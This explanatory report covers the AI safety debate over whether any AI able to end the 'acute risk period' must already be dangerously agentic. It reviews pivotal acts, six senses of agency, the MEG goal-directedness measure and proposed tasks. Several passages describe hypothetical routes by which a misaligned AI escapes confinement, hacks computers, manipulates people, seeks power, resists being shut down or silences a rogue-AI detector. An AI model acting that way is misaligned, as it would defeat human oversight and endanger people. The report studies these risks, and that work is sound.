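# Whether the weakest AI able to do transformative work must already be dangerously agentic

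## The question and its background

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence disagree about how much help they can safely get from AI itself. Some hold that any system able to do a job large enough to end the danger must already plan and pursue results so well that it could kill everyone if its aims were wrong. Others expect that weaker systems, systems confined to a narrow kind of work, or many systems each doing a small part could do such a job before any AI became that dangerous. The answer determines whether developers can rely on AI to solve the safety problem for them or must solve the hard part of it first. The disagreement is mostly about what happens by default with developers' current methods. Hardly anyone involved claims that a safe and sufficient system is impossible in principle.

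### Alignment, the acute risk period and the pivotal act

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to have the aims its developers intend. A system with other aims, or with tendencies that work like aims, is misaligned. Standards for alignment range from sharing human values fully to merely leaving humans alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the best-known pessimist in this dispute, sets a very low standard. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons for pessimism, he wrote that he would accept an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with human-like breadth of ability) that carried out one decisive engineering task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also wrote that researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a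 textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that work. Researchers don't have those methods now, and he thinks developers will get only one try at the level of capability where a mistake is fatal.

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys or permanently disempowers humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. One laboratory's caution cannot end the period, because other laboratories may be less careful. Yudkowsky guessed that five more actors would have the capability within two years of the first. MIRI (2017) arrived at the concept by reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that humanity would need a stable period without a deadline to choose such a future well, and that somebody must first end the acute risk period. That would require some new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way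 to get it soon enough was an AI directed at a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. MIRI therefore hoped for a "minimal aligned AGI", with the least capability sufficient for this purpose. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that minimal capability comes on top of thorough alignment work, after some readers took the goal as permission to skimp on safety and rely on the system's weakness. He reasoned that each extra capability is one more thing to align, and that a good design should fail safely even if the system proves much smarter than its builders planned.

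A pivotal act is a single large action, done with AI, that ends the acute risk period. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that burns all GPUs, the processors on which developers train and run AI. He does not recommend this, but chose it because it slightly overestimates the power required and because he could disown it when people objected. A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* objected that the concept artificially divides a continuous range of helpful actions and nudges people towards heroics, which are mostly not how anyone makes a complex system safer. The objection has some merit here, because years of accumulated research, or better defences across thousands of organisations, might end the period without any single pivotal act. In this report, a task is therefore *sufficient* if completing it would end the acute risk period, whether through a single act or gradually.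 A pessimist has to rule out the gradual routes as well as the single acts.

### Two thresholds

A system is passively safe if it is too limited to do harm, whatever its goals. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which he contrasts with a nuclear reactor core that stays safe only while the design properties that prevent a meltdown hold. A weak pivotal act would be a pivotal act that a passively safe AI could perform.

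The dispute is then about which of two thresholds is lower. The usefulness threshold, U(T, k), is the least capability at which a system of kind k can do task T. The danger threshold, D(k), is the least capability at which a system of kind k could cause a catastrophe if misaligned. If U(T, k) is below D(k), there is a range of capability in which the system can do T and is passively safe. Otherwise, any system of that kind that can do T could also cause a catastrophe if misaligned, so anyone who uses one must rely on its alignment or on the restraints placed on it.

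With the qualifier about available methods written in, the two positions are:

- Pessimist: for *every* sufficient task T and *every* kind of system k that developers could build in time by methods near the present ones, U(T, k) ≥ D(k).
- Optimist: for *some* sufficient task T and *some* such kind k, U(T, k) < D(k).

The two claims are exact opposites, but they are not equally easy to establish. One good counterexample would refute the pessimist, whereas a long run of failures by people who were seriously looking would be only some evidence for his view, since the next candidate might work. A good counterexample must meet demanding conditions. The task has to be sufficient, people must be unable to do it without the AI (or they would have done it already), and somebody has to be able to build the system before a rival builds a lethal one. Yudkowsky set out nearly the same conditions in *AGI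 Ruin*. He reported that when people suggest restricting an AI to some safe-sounding activity, the proposal sometimes fails because the activity requires dangerous cognition, but more often because it would not stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. Much of the argument over weak AI is therefore about whether the task is large enough, and has little to do with how the machine works.

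He also makes a positive argument that does not depend on the list of failures. People cannot end the danger now, partly because they face opponents of about their own ability who do not want to be stopped. Whatever ends it must therefore do things that people could not work out for themselves, and a machine that can do such things in the present world is not weak.

The short argument has a gap, because work can be out of reach for lack of labor and time as well as lack of insight. A large population of merely competent AI researchers running day and night might finish in a year what human researchers would finish in fifty, even if none of them had a thought beyond those of a good human researcher. Pessimists answer that such a population might be dangerous collectively. Capability therefore has to mean the combined capability of everything that is running, including the number of copies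 and their speed. Under that definition the gap remains, and closing it requires looking at particular tasks.

Both thresholds depend on how developers train the system. One that has learned only from machine-checked proofs might need enormous mathematical skill before it threatened anybody, while one that has learned from rewards for running a business might be a threat even if it were still poor at mathematics. The danger threshold also depends on the world's defences. Yudkowsky listed several routes to catastrophe: a system might get onto the internet without permission and pay a person to mix the ingredients of a weapon, build something smarter than itself on hacked computers, or manipulate the people it talks to. The easiest route still open sets the threshold, so screening DNA orders and improving computer security should raise it. He expects little from such measures because he thinks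 anything substantially smarter than humans can escape its confinement even if humans only read its outputs. He may well be right about systems far above human level, but this is less obvious for systems near human level, where most of the hope for safe and useful AI lies.

The time between the two thresholds also matters, not just their order. If capability climbs from the lower to the higher in a few weeks, the safe range exists but nobody gets any work done in it. Yudkowsky guessed in 2021 that the world would spend less than five years with roughly human-level AI before someone could turn that AI up until it destroyed the world. If the pessimist is right about the order, disaster does not necessarily follow, but somebody has to align, or reliably restrain, a system that is already past the danger threshold, on the first try that counts. Yudkowsky has separate reasons for thinking developers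 are not on course to manage this, and a reader could reject those and still agree with him that no weak pivotal act exists.

### How the dispute developed

People have long wanted an AI that only answers questions, and others have long objected to the idea. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* reproduces an early reply in which Yudkowsky argues that a question-answering machine needs goals to decide how to think, because it must choose what to learn and pick a good answer from a vast number of possible ones. He thought that answering a question seems to humans to involve no goals because they don't see the machinery behind the answer.

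In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a charity evaluator's critique of MIRI under its former name, Karnofsky (2012) proposed "tool AI" on the model of Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. In his scheme, an agent and a tool both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter on a fixed body of data. An agent then executes the action, while a tool tells a human what the action is, what it would probably lead to and what else scored well. Karnofsky reasoned that wherever programmers can separate the calculating from the executing, they can leave the executing out. He thought that a general intelligence in tool mode might help enough with the safety problem to make all earlier theory about it moot, an early form of the case for automated alignment research.

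Yudkowsky replied the same year, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, that planning tools and agents differ much less in their internal workings than in their outward behavior. He used the Rubik's Cube to show how much work "calculating" an answer can involve. Researchers took about fifteen years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another fifteen to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Native human planning ability was not enough, so people did original computer science and wrote new algorithms. A tool would have to do the same to beat their results. He also doubted that users could rely on the tool's summary of its results. If it recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, they cannot verify that the protein will fold as predicted. If the designers then require explanations that people understand and accept, they have built a machine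 that chooses its words for their effect on the listener.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Karnofsky won the argument outright. Yudkowsky did not show that a planner would execute its plans if nobody else did. He argued instead that the danger lies in how it searches for plans and explains them, and how much danger there is in either depends on how hard the problem is. Karnofsky pictured software with a separate line of code for each step. Modern systems are neural networks, which have no such lines to delete, and developers have turned text predictors into agents largely by running their text as commands. This is easy and commercially attractive, so developers may soon turn a tool into an agent.

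Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the field its terms for four types of AI. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for another. A sovereign pursues long-range objectives on its own, and a tool is a system whose designers did not mean it to pursue goals. Bostrom noted that each type could more or less imitate the others, so they do not differ in what they could ultimately do, and that their ranking by safety is less obvious than it looks.

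In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, tried to find exactly where they disagreed. Ngo proposed, as a pivotal act, using AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this was among the worst choices available, since it calls for a system that writes AI code and models human psychology in detail, and that anyone able to run such a system safely should do something less dangerous with it first. Ngo called this a crux, meaning that his wider view depended on it. They also disagreed about what to infer from GPT-3, OpenAI's text predictor of 2020. It could do a fair amount of reasoning and showed little sign of pursuing goals, which Ngo took as a hint that understanding can advance faster than agency. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had memorised a great many shallow patterns and would not grow into a true AGI by scale alone, so he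 considered its passivity weak evidence about the systems that would matter. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written later that month, starts from the observation that AI had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had expected to need. This is a fair reason to distrust confident estimates of how capable an AI must be to be useful, but it is weaker support for any particular low estimate, since chess has fixed rules and a clear winner and alignment research has neither.

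*AGI Ruin* followed in 2022 and stated without qualification the pessimist's universal claim that there are no weak pivotal acts. By 2026 AI laboratories were using AI for much of their own research, so part of what Ngo and Yudkowsky had to imagine can now be observed. But building the next model and making it safe are different jobs, and an AI's success at one does not show how capable it must be to be useful at the other.

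### Who stands where

Yudkowsky holds that nothing able to end the acute risk period is passively safe. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, expects that an AI able to complete long and novel tasks will also behave in ways that amount to wanting things. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks much of the trouble lies in how people make the request, because people who do not understand a problem cannot state it or judge the answer well enough to get what they need.

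Ngo expects AI to become strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at narrow work such as alignment research, before it is strongly superhuman at seeking power. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks the pivotal act is a misguided frame, and that AI systems can shorten the period of risk through research, demonstrations of danger and many other ordinary contributions. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that a range of bounded services could provide very high capability without a single unified agent. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to help greatly with safety but still unable to disempower humanity, given the defences in place at the time.

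## What "dangerously agentic" can mean

Writers on both sides of the dispute use "agentic" for at least six different properties. A system can have some of these without the others, so an argument that moves from one property to another needs a further premise connecting them.

### Six senses

Yudkowsky's sense is the broadest. *Consequentialist cognition* means finding actions or plans by searching for those whose predicted outcomes score well, and he thinks a strong enough search of this kind is dangerous wherever it takes place. To stop people from picturing a mind with drives, he asks them to imagine an "outcome pump", a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no beliefs or desires, but people near it still have reason to worry. In 2021 Soares restated the point by saying that the consequentialism is in the plan, not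 in the thinking behind it. On this view, a workable plan for a very hard goal already contains the dangerous part, even if it is only written on a sheet of paper. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a paraphrased conversation with Wentworth, applies this to an oracle that lists plans for curing cancer but doesn't choose or carry out any of them. Wentworth argues that it is hard to find a plan that is both effective and harmless, because most plans that would work involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring them are bad for people. Human values are complicated, he argues, and few plans happen to respect them.

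Ngo uses "agency" more narrowly, to mean roughly having large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long timeframes. These motivations are the system's own goals about the real world, and a system could understand biology better than any human while having hardly any such goals. He also thinks a system can have some components of human agency without the others. In his view, a chief executive needs coherence over long periods, long-term memory, motivation and the ability to monitor her own thinking, whereas mathematics depends much more on recognising patterns. Humans have all these components because their ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment. An AI that has only learned to answer questions might never acquire most of them.

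In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* Ngo offered a second interpretation, that agency is close to having a comparative advantage in "taking-over-world style tasks". This differs from the first because comparative advantage is relative, so a system far better at science than at seizing power would count as barely agentic even if it could seize power easily. Ngo acknowledged that his reasoning stops being useful once systems are that general, but he hopes it still applies to the first systems able to do a pivotal task.

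In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares says an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. The definition applies equally to a goal that a user typed in a minute ago and to one that the system has kept through years of contrary instructions.

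When companies talk about "AI agents", they usually mean autonomy, the ability to work on a long task without supervision and without losing track of it. In 2021, Ngo imagined a system that could run scientific experiments for hours or days but would forget what it was doing after a week or a month. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes an attempt to predict this ability from simple tests of traits such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at r = 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The result is preliminary. The tests also measure skills that help with any task, so a high score does not indicate that an agent has aims its developers did not intend.

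Carlsmith needed a definition specific enough to support an argument about catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) he combined three conditions:

- *Advanced capability:* the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy.
- *Agentic planning:* it has objectives, uses models of the world to work out how to achieve them, and carries out the resulting plans.
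- *Strategic awareness:* those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

A strategically aware system could answer questions such as "What would happen if I tried to stop people turning me off?" about as well as a human could, and would use the same knowledge when planning. Carlsmith calls a system that meets all three conditions an APS system. He does not require it to maximise a formal utility function, keep its objectives between tasks or be a single program. A system that can only answer questions may qualify, but one that merely writes out plans qualifies only if it selects its outputs to promote its own objectives. Carlsmith considers his capability condition closer to necessary than to sufficient for danger, and he doubts that any threshold is both.

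The remaining sense is *harm capacity*, the ability to do great damage if someone directs the system to do it. A program that designed pathogens on request would have it without having any goals. Harm capacity differs from being past the danger threshold, which concerns catastrophes that a system could cause through its own misalignment. Carlsmith illustrates why the difference matters with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or outwit the people containing it. An AI that does not seek power can do only as much damage as its existing power allows, and it will not resist when people step in. One commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* proposed, as a rule of thumb, that an AI that people could deploy to take over the world is highly likely to do so unintentionally. If so, most systems with that much harm capacity would also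 be past the danger threshold. The rule is plausible for an AI that would run the takeover itself, but much less so for the pathogen designer, which would need a person to supply the intention and do the laboratory work.

### Six systems

The table applies the six senses to six kinds of system. The planner for imaginary situations is a hypothetical system that takes a user's description of a world and a goal, and returns the best plan for that world. The coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs the program, reads the errors and tries again.

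| System | Consequentialist cognition | Goals of its own about the real world | Behaviorist wanting | Autonomy | APS conditions | Harm capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Strong, over board positions | None | On the board only | For one game | Planning only | Negligible |
| Protein-structure predictor | Little or none when running | None | None | None | None | Some, as an aid to a weapon designer |
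| Theorem prover | Strong, over proof steps | None by default | Within the proof only | For one proof | Planning, arguably | Small |
| Planner for imaginary situations | Strong, over possible futures | None if it works as described | In the plan, not in action | None | Not met, since it executes nothing | Large if someone carries out its plans |
| Chatbot that writes a plan | Some; how much is unclear | Unclear | Only while a user keeps asking | One reply at a time | Not met if it writes the plan only because someone asked | Depends on how good the plan is |
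| Coding agent | Some, partly by trial and error | Unclear | Yes, towards the task it has | Yes, up to a limit | Planning; the rest depends on the model | Large if it can hack and has internet access |

Soares counted chess play as a modest case of behaviorist wanting, because a good engine reaches checkmate however its opponent moves. A commenter on his post objected that he could flip over the board, or refuse to move the engine's pieces, and the engine would do nothing to stop him. He argued that if the engine nevertheless wants to win, we can't infer anything from an AI's wanting about how it will behave in the world, and if it doesn't, an AI can plan far ahead without wanting. Both are right about the facts, because whether a system steers around obstacles depends on which ones it can represent, and those in chess are all on the board. Carlsmith treats the game-playing systems AlphaGo,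 AlphaZero and MuZero as agentic planners but denies that AlphaGo has strategic awareness, because its models are limited to the Go board.

A powerful search can therefore be harmless if its subject is narrow enough. Yudkowsky agrees that AI already outperforms humans at many tasks without any search general enough to attempt a takeover. He is concerned about search whose subject includes the real world. Another commenter on *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* pointed out that the same task can be given to either kind of search. Chess engines consider only chess moves because programmers can describe the whole space of moves and confine the search to it. A powerful, fully general AI told to be the best at chess might acquire resources or get rid of its opponents.

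The protein-structure predictor takes a sequence of amino acids and returns a shape. Carlsmith lists a related job, classifying proteins, among those that do not seem to need agentic planning at current levels of performance. One could object that search took place during training, when an algorithm adjusted the predictor's parameters to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about cats. An observer may find no part of a cat's brain that searches for ways to catch mice, because past successes and failures adjusted many small parts that now work together to catch them. So a system with no visible search may still be consequentialist. But the cat's brain was adjusted based on whether the cat caught the mouse, which is an event in the world, while the predictor was adjusted based on whether it got the shape right.

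The last two rows may describe the same language model with different software around it. A model that only answers questions does nothing between them. If a program runs the model in a loop, repeatedly asking it for the next step, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened, the combination will steer around obstacles for as long as the program runs. One commenter on Soares's post suggested specifying which part of the system is under discussion. The model and its loop together may have worrying wants even if the model alone has none. Another commenter thought that wanting comes in degrees, and that the language models of 2023, with suitable prompts and a loop, already wanted things to some extent.

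### Measuring goal-directedness

Some of these judgements could in principle become measurements. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behavior. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of what the system will do. One assumes that the system is pursuing a stated goal with some degree of competence, and the other assumes that it chooses at random. The more the goal improves the prediction, the higher the score:

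$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the system's actual policy, which gives the probability that it takes each option in each situation, and U is the utility function that scores outcomes. Each D is a decision, Pa_D is the information it depends on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. For every achievable average score, the set Π_U contains the most random policy that achieves it. The prediction therefore assumes a goal, a level of skill, and as little else as possible.

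In MacDermott and colleagues' simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. If it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best goal-based prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess has ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the behavior relates to the cheese by accident.

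They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, so a planner whose output nobody reads scores zero for every goal about the outside world. If someone starts carrying out its plans, the planner's score can rise even though nothing inside it has changed.

The score's maximum grows with the number of decisions and options, so the score does not rank systems by danger. A system that makes forty decisions with thirty options each could score up to 40 × ln 30, or about 136, nearly two hundred times the mouse's maximum. A strong chess engine could outscore a dangerous agent that needed to make only a few decisions. The investigator must also name the goal, or a class of candidate goals. A commenter on Soares's post noted that any sequence of behavior maximizes some utility function. If the class includes a function that rewards exactly what the system did, any system that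 acts without randomness gets the top score. MEG is closest to behaviorist wanting. An investigator would also have to vary the instructions to tell whether a goal belongs to the system or to its user. MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms only in small-scale experiments.

### Where the argument changes senses

In short, the pessimist argues that any AI able to end the acute risk period must be agentic, and that an agentic AI is dangerous if misaligned, so any AI able to end the period is dangerous if misaligned. The argument is valid only if "agentic" means the same thing in both premises, but each premise is most plausible under a different meaning of the word.

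The premise that useful work needs agency is most plausible if "agency" means consequentialist cognition. Designing a working fusion plant means picking the few designs with good predicted results from a vast number of options, and it is hard to see how anyone could do it otherwise. It is much less clear that the designer needs a personal stake in the outcome, since an engineer can work out how to build a plant that she would rather nobody built.

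Agency is most plausibly dangerous when it means that a system has goals of its own, or that it wants things in the real world in the behaviorist sense. *Outcome-seeking* means using consequentialist cognition to bring about real-world results, overcoming obstacles and going beyond the assigned task. Carlsmith expects sufficiently capable planners with strategic awareness to have reasons by default to gain and keep power, because power helps with most objectives. People trying to shut down or correct such a system would be obstacles to it. This reasoning does not apply to a chess engine, however deep its search.

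In the comments on Soares's post, Christiano argued that the step from "the system achieved a long task" to "the system will undermine your safety measures" gets most of its force from "equivocating between definitions of want". He proposed taking a system that is good at saying which action would produce the most X and asking it the same question about Y. If it answers equally well, it has a general skill at predicting what actions lead to, and the user controls what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk, he wrote, depend heavily on people being unable to control what an AI wants and unable to test it.

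Soares's defenders answer that a want is still a want even if users can read and change it. They propose to establish that ability on long tasks goes with wanting before arguing about whether people will be able to inspect and control the wants of future systems. This is a fair account of his title, but they still need a separate argument for the danger. The behaviorist definition can't provide one, because it covers both obedient and rebellious systems.

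In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo exposed a related gap in the argument about searching through plans by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. These ranged from beating a chess grandmaster, through proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company, to solving alignment and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for every task, but it clearly fails for chess, and Ngo was willing to suppose that it succeeds for the galaxy. The argument alone therefore doesn't show where in between the danger begins. One reply was that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo asked why the danger should not begin with tasks half as tricky, or ten times as tricky. Another commenter admitted that nobody knows the exact threshold, but was confident that outcompeting established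 firms with a real product lay beyond it. He reasoned that an AI able to outwit competitors is close to realising that it could outwit people in general, though it might realise this and still be too weak to win.

Pessimists reply to the charge of equivocation that the senses differ, but that a system with powerful search is one small change away from being agentic in the other senses. Yudkowsky made this reply to Ngo about a planner for imaginary situations, which becomes a planner for the real one as soon as someone gives it a description of the actual world. The step from printing plans to executing them, as with tool AI, is just as short. Yudkowsky thinks the ability to plan is already dangerous before either change is made.

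This reply is strong for behaviorist wanting and autonomy, because the change is easy and an AI that can design a fusion plant on paper must already be able to anticipate obstacles and revise its plans. The reply is weaker for goals of the system's own. Connecting a planner to the world gives it whatever goal the user typed in, so a misaligned goal would have to come from elsewhere, most likely training. Yudkowsky thinks training could produce one. Natural selection favoured whatever helped humans leave descendants, but it did not produce people who explicitly care about leaving as many as possible. He argues that training on imaginary problems might likewise fail to produce a planner that cares only about imaginary problems. Ngo has what he calls a fairly strong prior that an AI is unlikely to develop something like a model of itself without considerable pressure in that direction. They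 disagree about what training produces, which a definition of agency cannot settle.

A planner with no connection to the world is a different kind of system from the same planner running in a loop, and the danger threshold may be much lower for the connected one. Optimists can admit that connecting the planner is a small change, as long as the disconnected planner is enough for the task and nobody connects it before the task is done. Pessimists expect one of these conditions to fail by default, either because a sufficient task needs a system that acts and replans as it goes, or because a competitor with a similar planner will connect it within months.

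## Tasks proposed to end the period of acute risk

A safe AI can end the period of acute risk only if it can do a task that would be enough to end it. Researchers have proposed about half a dozen such tasks, and pessimists reject them all.

### Three conditions

In *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI also publishes in an edited version, Yudkowsky argues that no weak pivotal act exists. Such an act would have to meet three conditions at once:

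- *Weakness:* the AI that does it is too limited to be dangerous, whatever its goals.
- *Sufficiency:* it stops every other project from building an AI that destroys the world, including projects that have not started yet.
- *Need:* people cannot already do it without AI.

The task must be possible for a weak AI, beyond what people can do, and sufficient to end the period of acute risk. Tasks that meet only two of these conditions are easy to find. Yudkowsky imagines releasing a chatbot on Twitter to give scientifically literate arguments about everything. A weak AI could do this, and people couldn't do it in such volume, but a careless laboratory would still destroy the world six months later. A worldwide halt to the production of AI chips might be sufficient and would require no dangerous AI, but governments could begin it today if they were willing. Destroying every AI chip on Earth would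 be sufficient and is beyond what people can do, but a machine that could do it wouldn't be weak.

Yudkowsky argues that a machine able to do what people cannot is not weak. Pessimists also argue that an AI able to stop rival laboratories against their will could probably break into well-guarded data centres, and so could probably get past its own laboratory's safeguards. This second argument is persuasive for tasks that involve force, but it does not apply to tasks that the rivals would accept or even welcome.

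The need condition also rules out some proposals that look safe because the AI produces very little. In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested training an AI to give only a short, high-level description of a plan. Yudkowsky replied that he could safely write a one-line program that printed an instruction telling Ngo to save the world. Such a plan is useless because it leaves all the difficult work to Ngo. A useful plan would have to be one that people could follow but had failed to think of, and Yudkowsky thought the danger lay in whatever made it so hard to find.

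### "Melt all GPUs"

Yudkowsky uses burning or melting all GPUs as a stand-in for a pivotal act, to show roughly how much power he thinks the task requires. In the version he described to Ngo, self-replicating nanomachines spread through the open air and melt every GPU they find. He thinks this would be needlessly difficult to align, because the machines would have to find their targets in a very complicated environment without damaging anything else. He has another act in mind that he considers easier to align. He has not said what it is, only that, like every pivotal act he knows of, it lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people treat as acceptable in public debate.

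This well-known example gives the pessimist's argument limited support. Showing that one task is sufficient puts only an upper bound on the capability an AI needs, since an easier task might also be sufficient, and the pessimist has to establish a lower bound. Yudkowsky calls the example a *mild* overestimate, which implies that the minimum is not far below it, but nobody can check this without knowing what the easier task is.

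How quickly a task can be completed matters as much as how powerful it is. Yudkowsky told Ngo that in the best case there would be three months to two years when only a very few actors had AGI and could choose not to scale it up to the point of destroying the world. *AGI Ruin* gives similar figures of six months or three years. A comment on MIRI's 2024 strategy update quotes the related view that people will probably kill themselves by accident within a few years of having AGIs unless a pivotal act occurs. A task that takes ten years would be too slow under any of these estimates.

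Yudkowsky adds that an AI could not practise such a task. Developers train AI systems by letting them fail at little expense, often millions of times, but an AI could not fail a thousand times at burning all GPUs because people would notice. It would have to succeed at something very unlike its training. He knows of no task that an AI could learn through millions of safe, inexpensive attempts and that would stop the next project from destroying the world.

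### The candidates

Ngo offered three of the candidate tasks in the 2021 conversation. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described a defensive system in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), and MIRI's 2024 strategy update mentions human enhancement. A defender of pivotal acts raised brain emulation in a reply to Critch, and Yudkowsky considered the proof as a hypothetical case.

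| Task | Proposer | What the AI contributes | Hardest step | Condition that fails, according to critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Ngo | Finds methods faster than people can | Understanding and testing systems more capable than itself | Weakness |
| Monitoring of AI projects | Ngo | Perhaps help in detecting secret projects | Getting states to accept enough monitoring | Sufficiency, and perhaps need |
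| Persuading leaders | Ngo | Arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger | Convincing people who have reasons to continue | Weakness |
| Human cognitive enhancement | Soares and Yudkowsky | Possibly nothing | Finishing in time | Sufficiency, unless there is a long delay |
| Brain emulation | A defender of pivotal acts | Designs the technology to copy human brains into computers | Making accurate copies that run fast | Weakness |
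| Defensive security and verified software | Critch, as part of an "AI immune system" | Secures computers, and detects and shuts down rogue AI | Making a worldwide detector that an AI cannot hack | Weakness or sufficiency |
| A machine-checked proof | Yudkowsky, as a hypothetical | The proof | Finding a theorem whose proof would end the danger | Sufficiency |

Most optimists rely on alignment research as the task that would end the acute risk. Yudkowsky told Ngo that building a "Friendly AI", one that shares human interests, was the only decisive thing he could think of for a mind just barely smarter than a human. He also thought that aligning an AI to do that job would be incredibly hard, and that an AI aligned well enough to do it would already be a Friendly AI. Even if the research succeeds, a safe design ends the acute risk period only if every capable developer adopts it, or if somebody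 uses the resulting AI to stop those who don't. A correct design might therefore not be enough if it costs more or works less well than a dangerous one.

Of the proposed tasks, monitoring requires the least from the AI. Ngo had in mind monitoring all potential AGI projects closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was racing in secret. Yudkowsky thought that states would not accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that any they did accept would fail once knowledge of how to build AGI spread. He also objected that the AI would do so little of the work that people could try monitoring now, though he warned them not to because he expected the attempt to backfire badly.

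Yudkowsky's objection is about politics rather than intelligence. Ngo had predicted that Yudkowsky would not find the proposal pivotal enough, and chose not to argue about geopolitics because he thought they both had more to contribute on how minds work. This left a possible counterexample largely unexamined. If states would accept effective monitoring, the most useful AI might be fairly ordinary software for analysing satellite images, chip sales or electricity use.

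Ngo proposed giving leaders arguments, demonstrations or proofs compelling enough to scare them into holding back AI progress. Yudkowsky called this superhuman manipulation and considered it about the worst domain in which to align an AI. His objection seems right for an AI that chooses whatever words will change a minister's mind, but wrong for a demonstration that frightens people because the danger is real, especially if independent experts can repeat it. In its 2024 update, MIRI wrote that developments such as the release of ChatGPT seemed to have shifted the Overton window in many groups and increased discussion of extinction risk among policymakers, although ChatGPT was a commercial product and not part of a plan to persuade them. This suggests demonstrations can move people, but MIRI thought public opinion would have to shift further before the world changed course, and it is uncertain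 whether demonstrations can shift it that far.

The two proposals for smarter people differ in how much AI they involve. According to a footnote in MIRI's update, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should pursue human cognitive enhancement rather than attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. Enhancement could proceed without advanced AI, but almost certainly not within two years. Brain emulation would use an AGI to develop the technology for running detailed copies of human brains on computers. Thousands of copies of the best thinkers, running very fast, could then monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. This would be less destructive than melting GPUs, and its proposer expects it to be easier to align, but he did not claim that the AI would be safe because it was weak. An AI able to work out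 how to copy a human brain would have to be an extremely good scientist.

### How secure a defence could be

Critch's "AI immune system" would make the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, much more secure, and would use a distributed network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters to physically shut down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Critch admitted that the idea needed many more details and improvements, and asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would be enough.

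Yudkowsky asked in the comments what "way more secure" meant. One possibility was that superhuman AGIs would rewrite the world's software so that nobody could hack it. The obvious method is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. But such a proof usually assumes that the hardware works as designed. Yudkowsky pointed to Rowhammer, an attack that exploits physical effects in memory chips to change data the attacker should not have access to.

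Another commenter thought Rowhammer was a poor reason for despair. To use it, an attacker must know the exact hardware and software, run code on the target, and sustain the attack without interruption for minutes to days. Engineers can prevent this by building machines that run code only from read-only memory, accept very few kinds of input, and compare the results of three separate computers. He considered such systems effectively unhackable and thought people could design them without superhuman AI.

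A third participant replied that this would not work for the part that detects rogue AI. The detector would have to process large amounts of complicated data from untrusted computers, and somebody would keep updating its software, so it would be large, programmable and probably hackable. An intruder would only have to silence the alarm for long enough to disable some emitters or move to computers the emitters could not reach. False alarms would also be a problem. The commenter who had defended secure hardware suspected that a non-nuclear pulse emitter would in practice be an explosive device, in which case the system might respond to a suspected rogue AI in another country by firing a missile at it.

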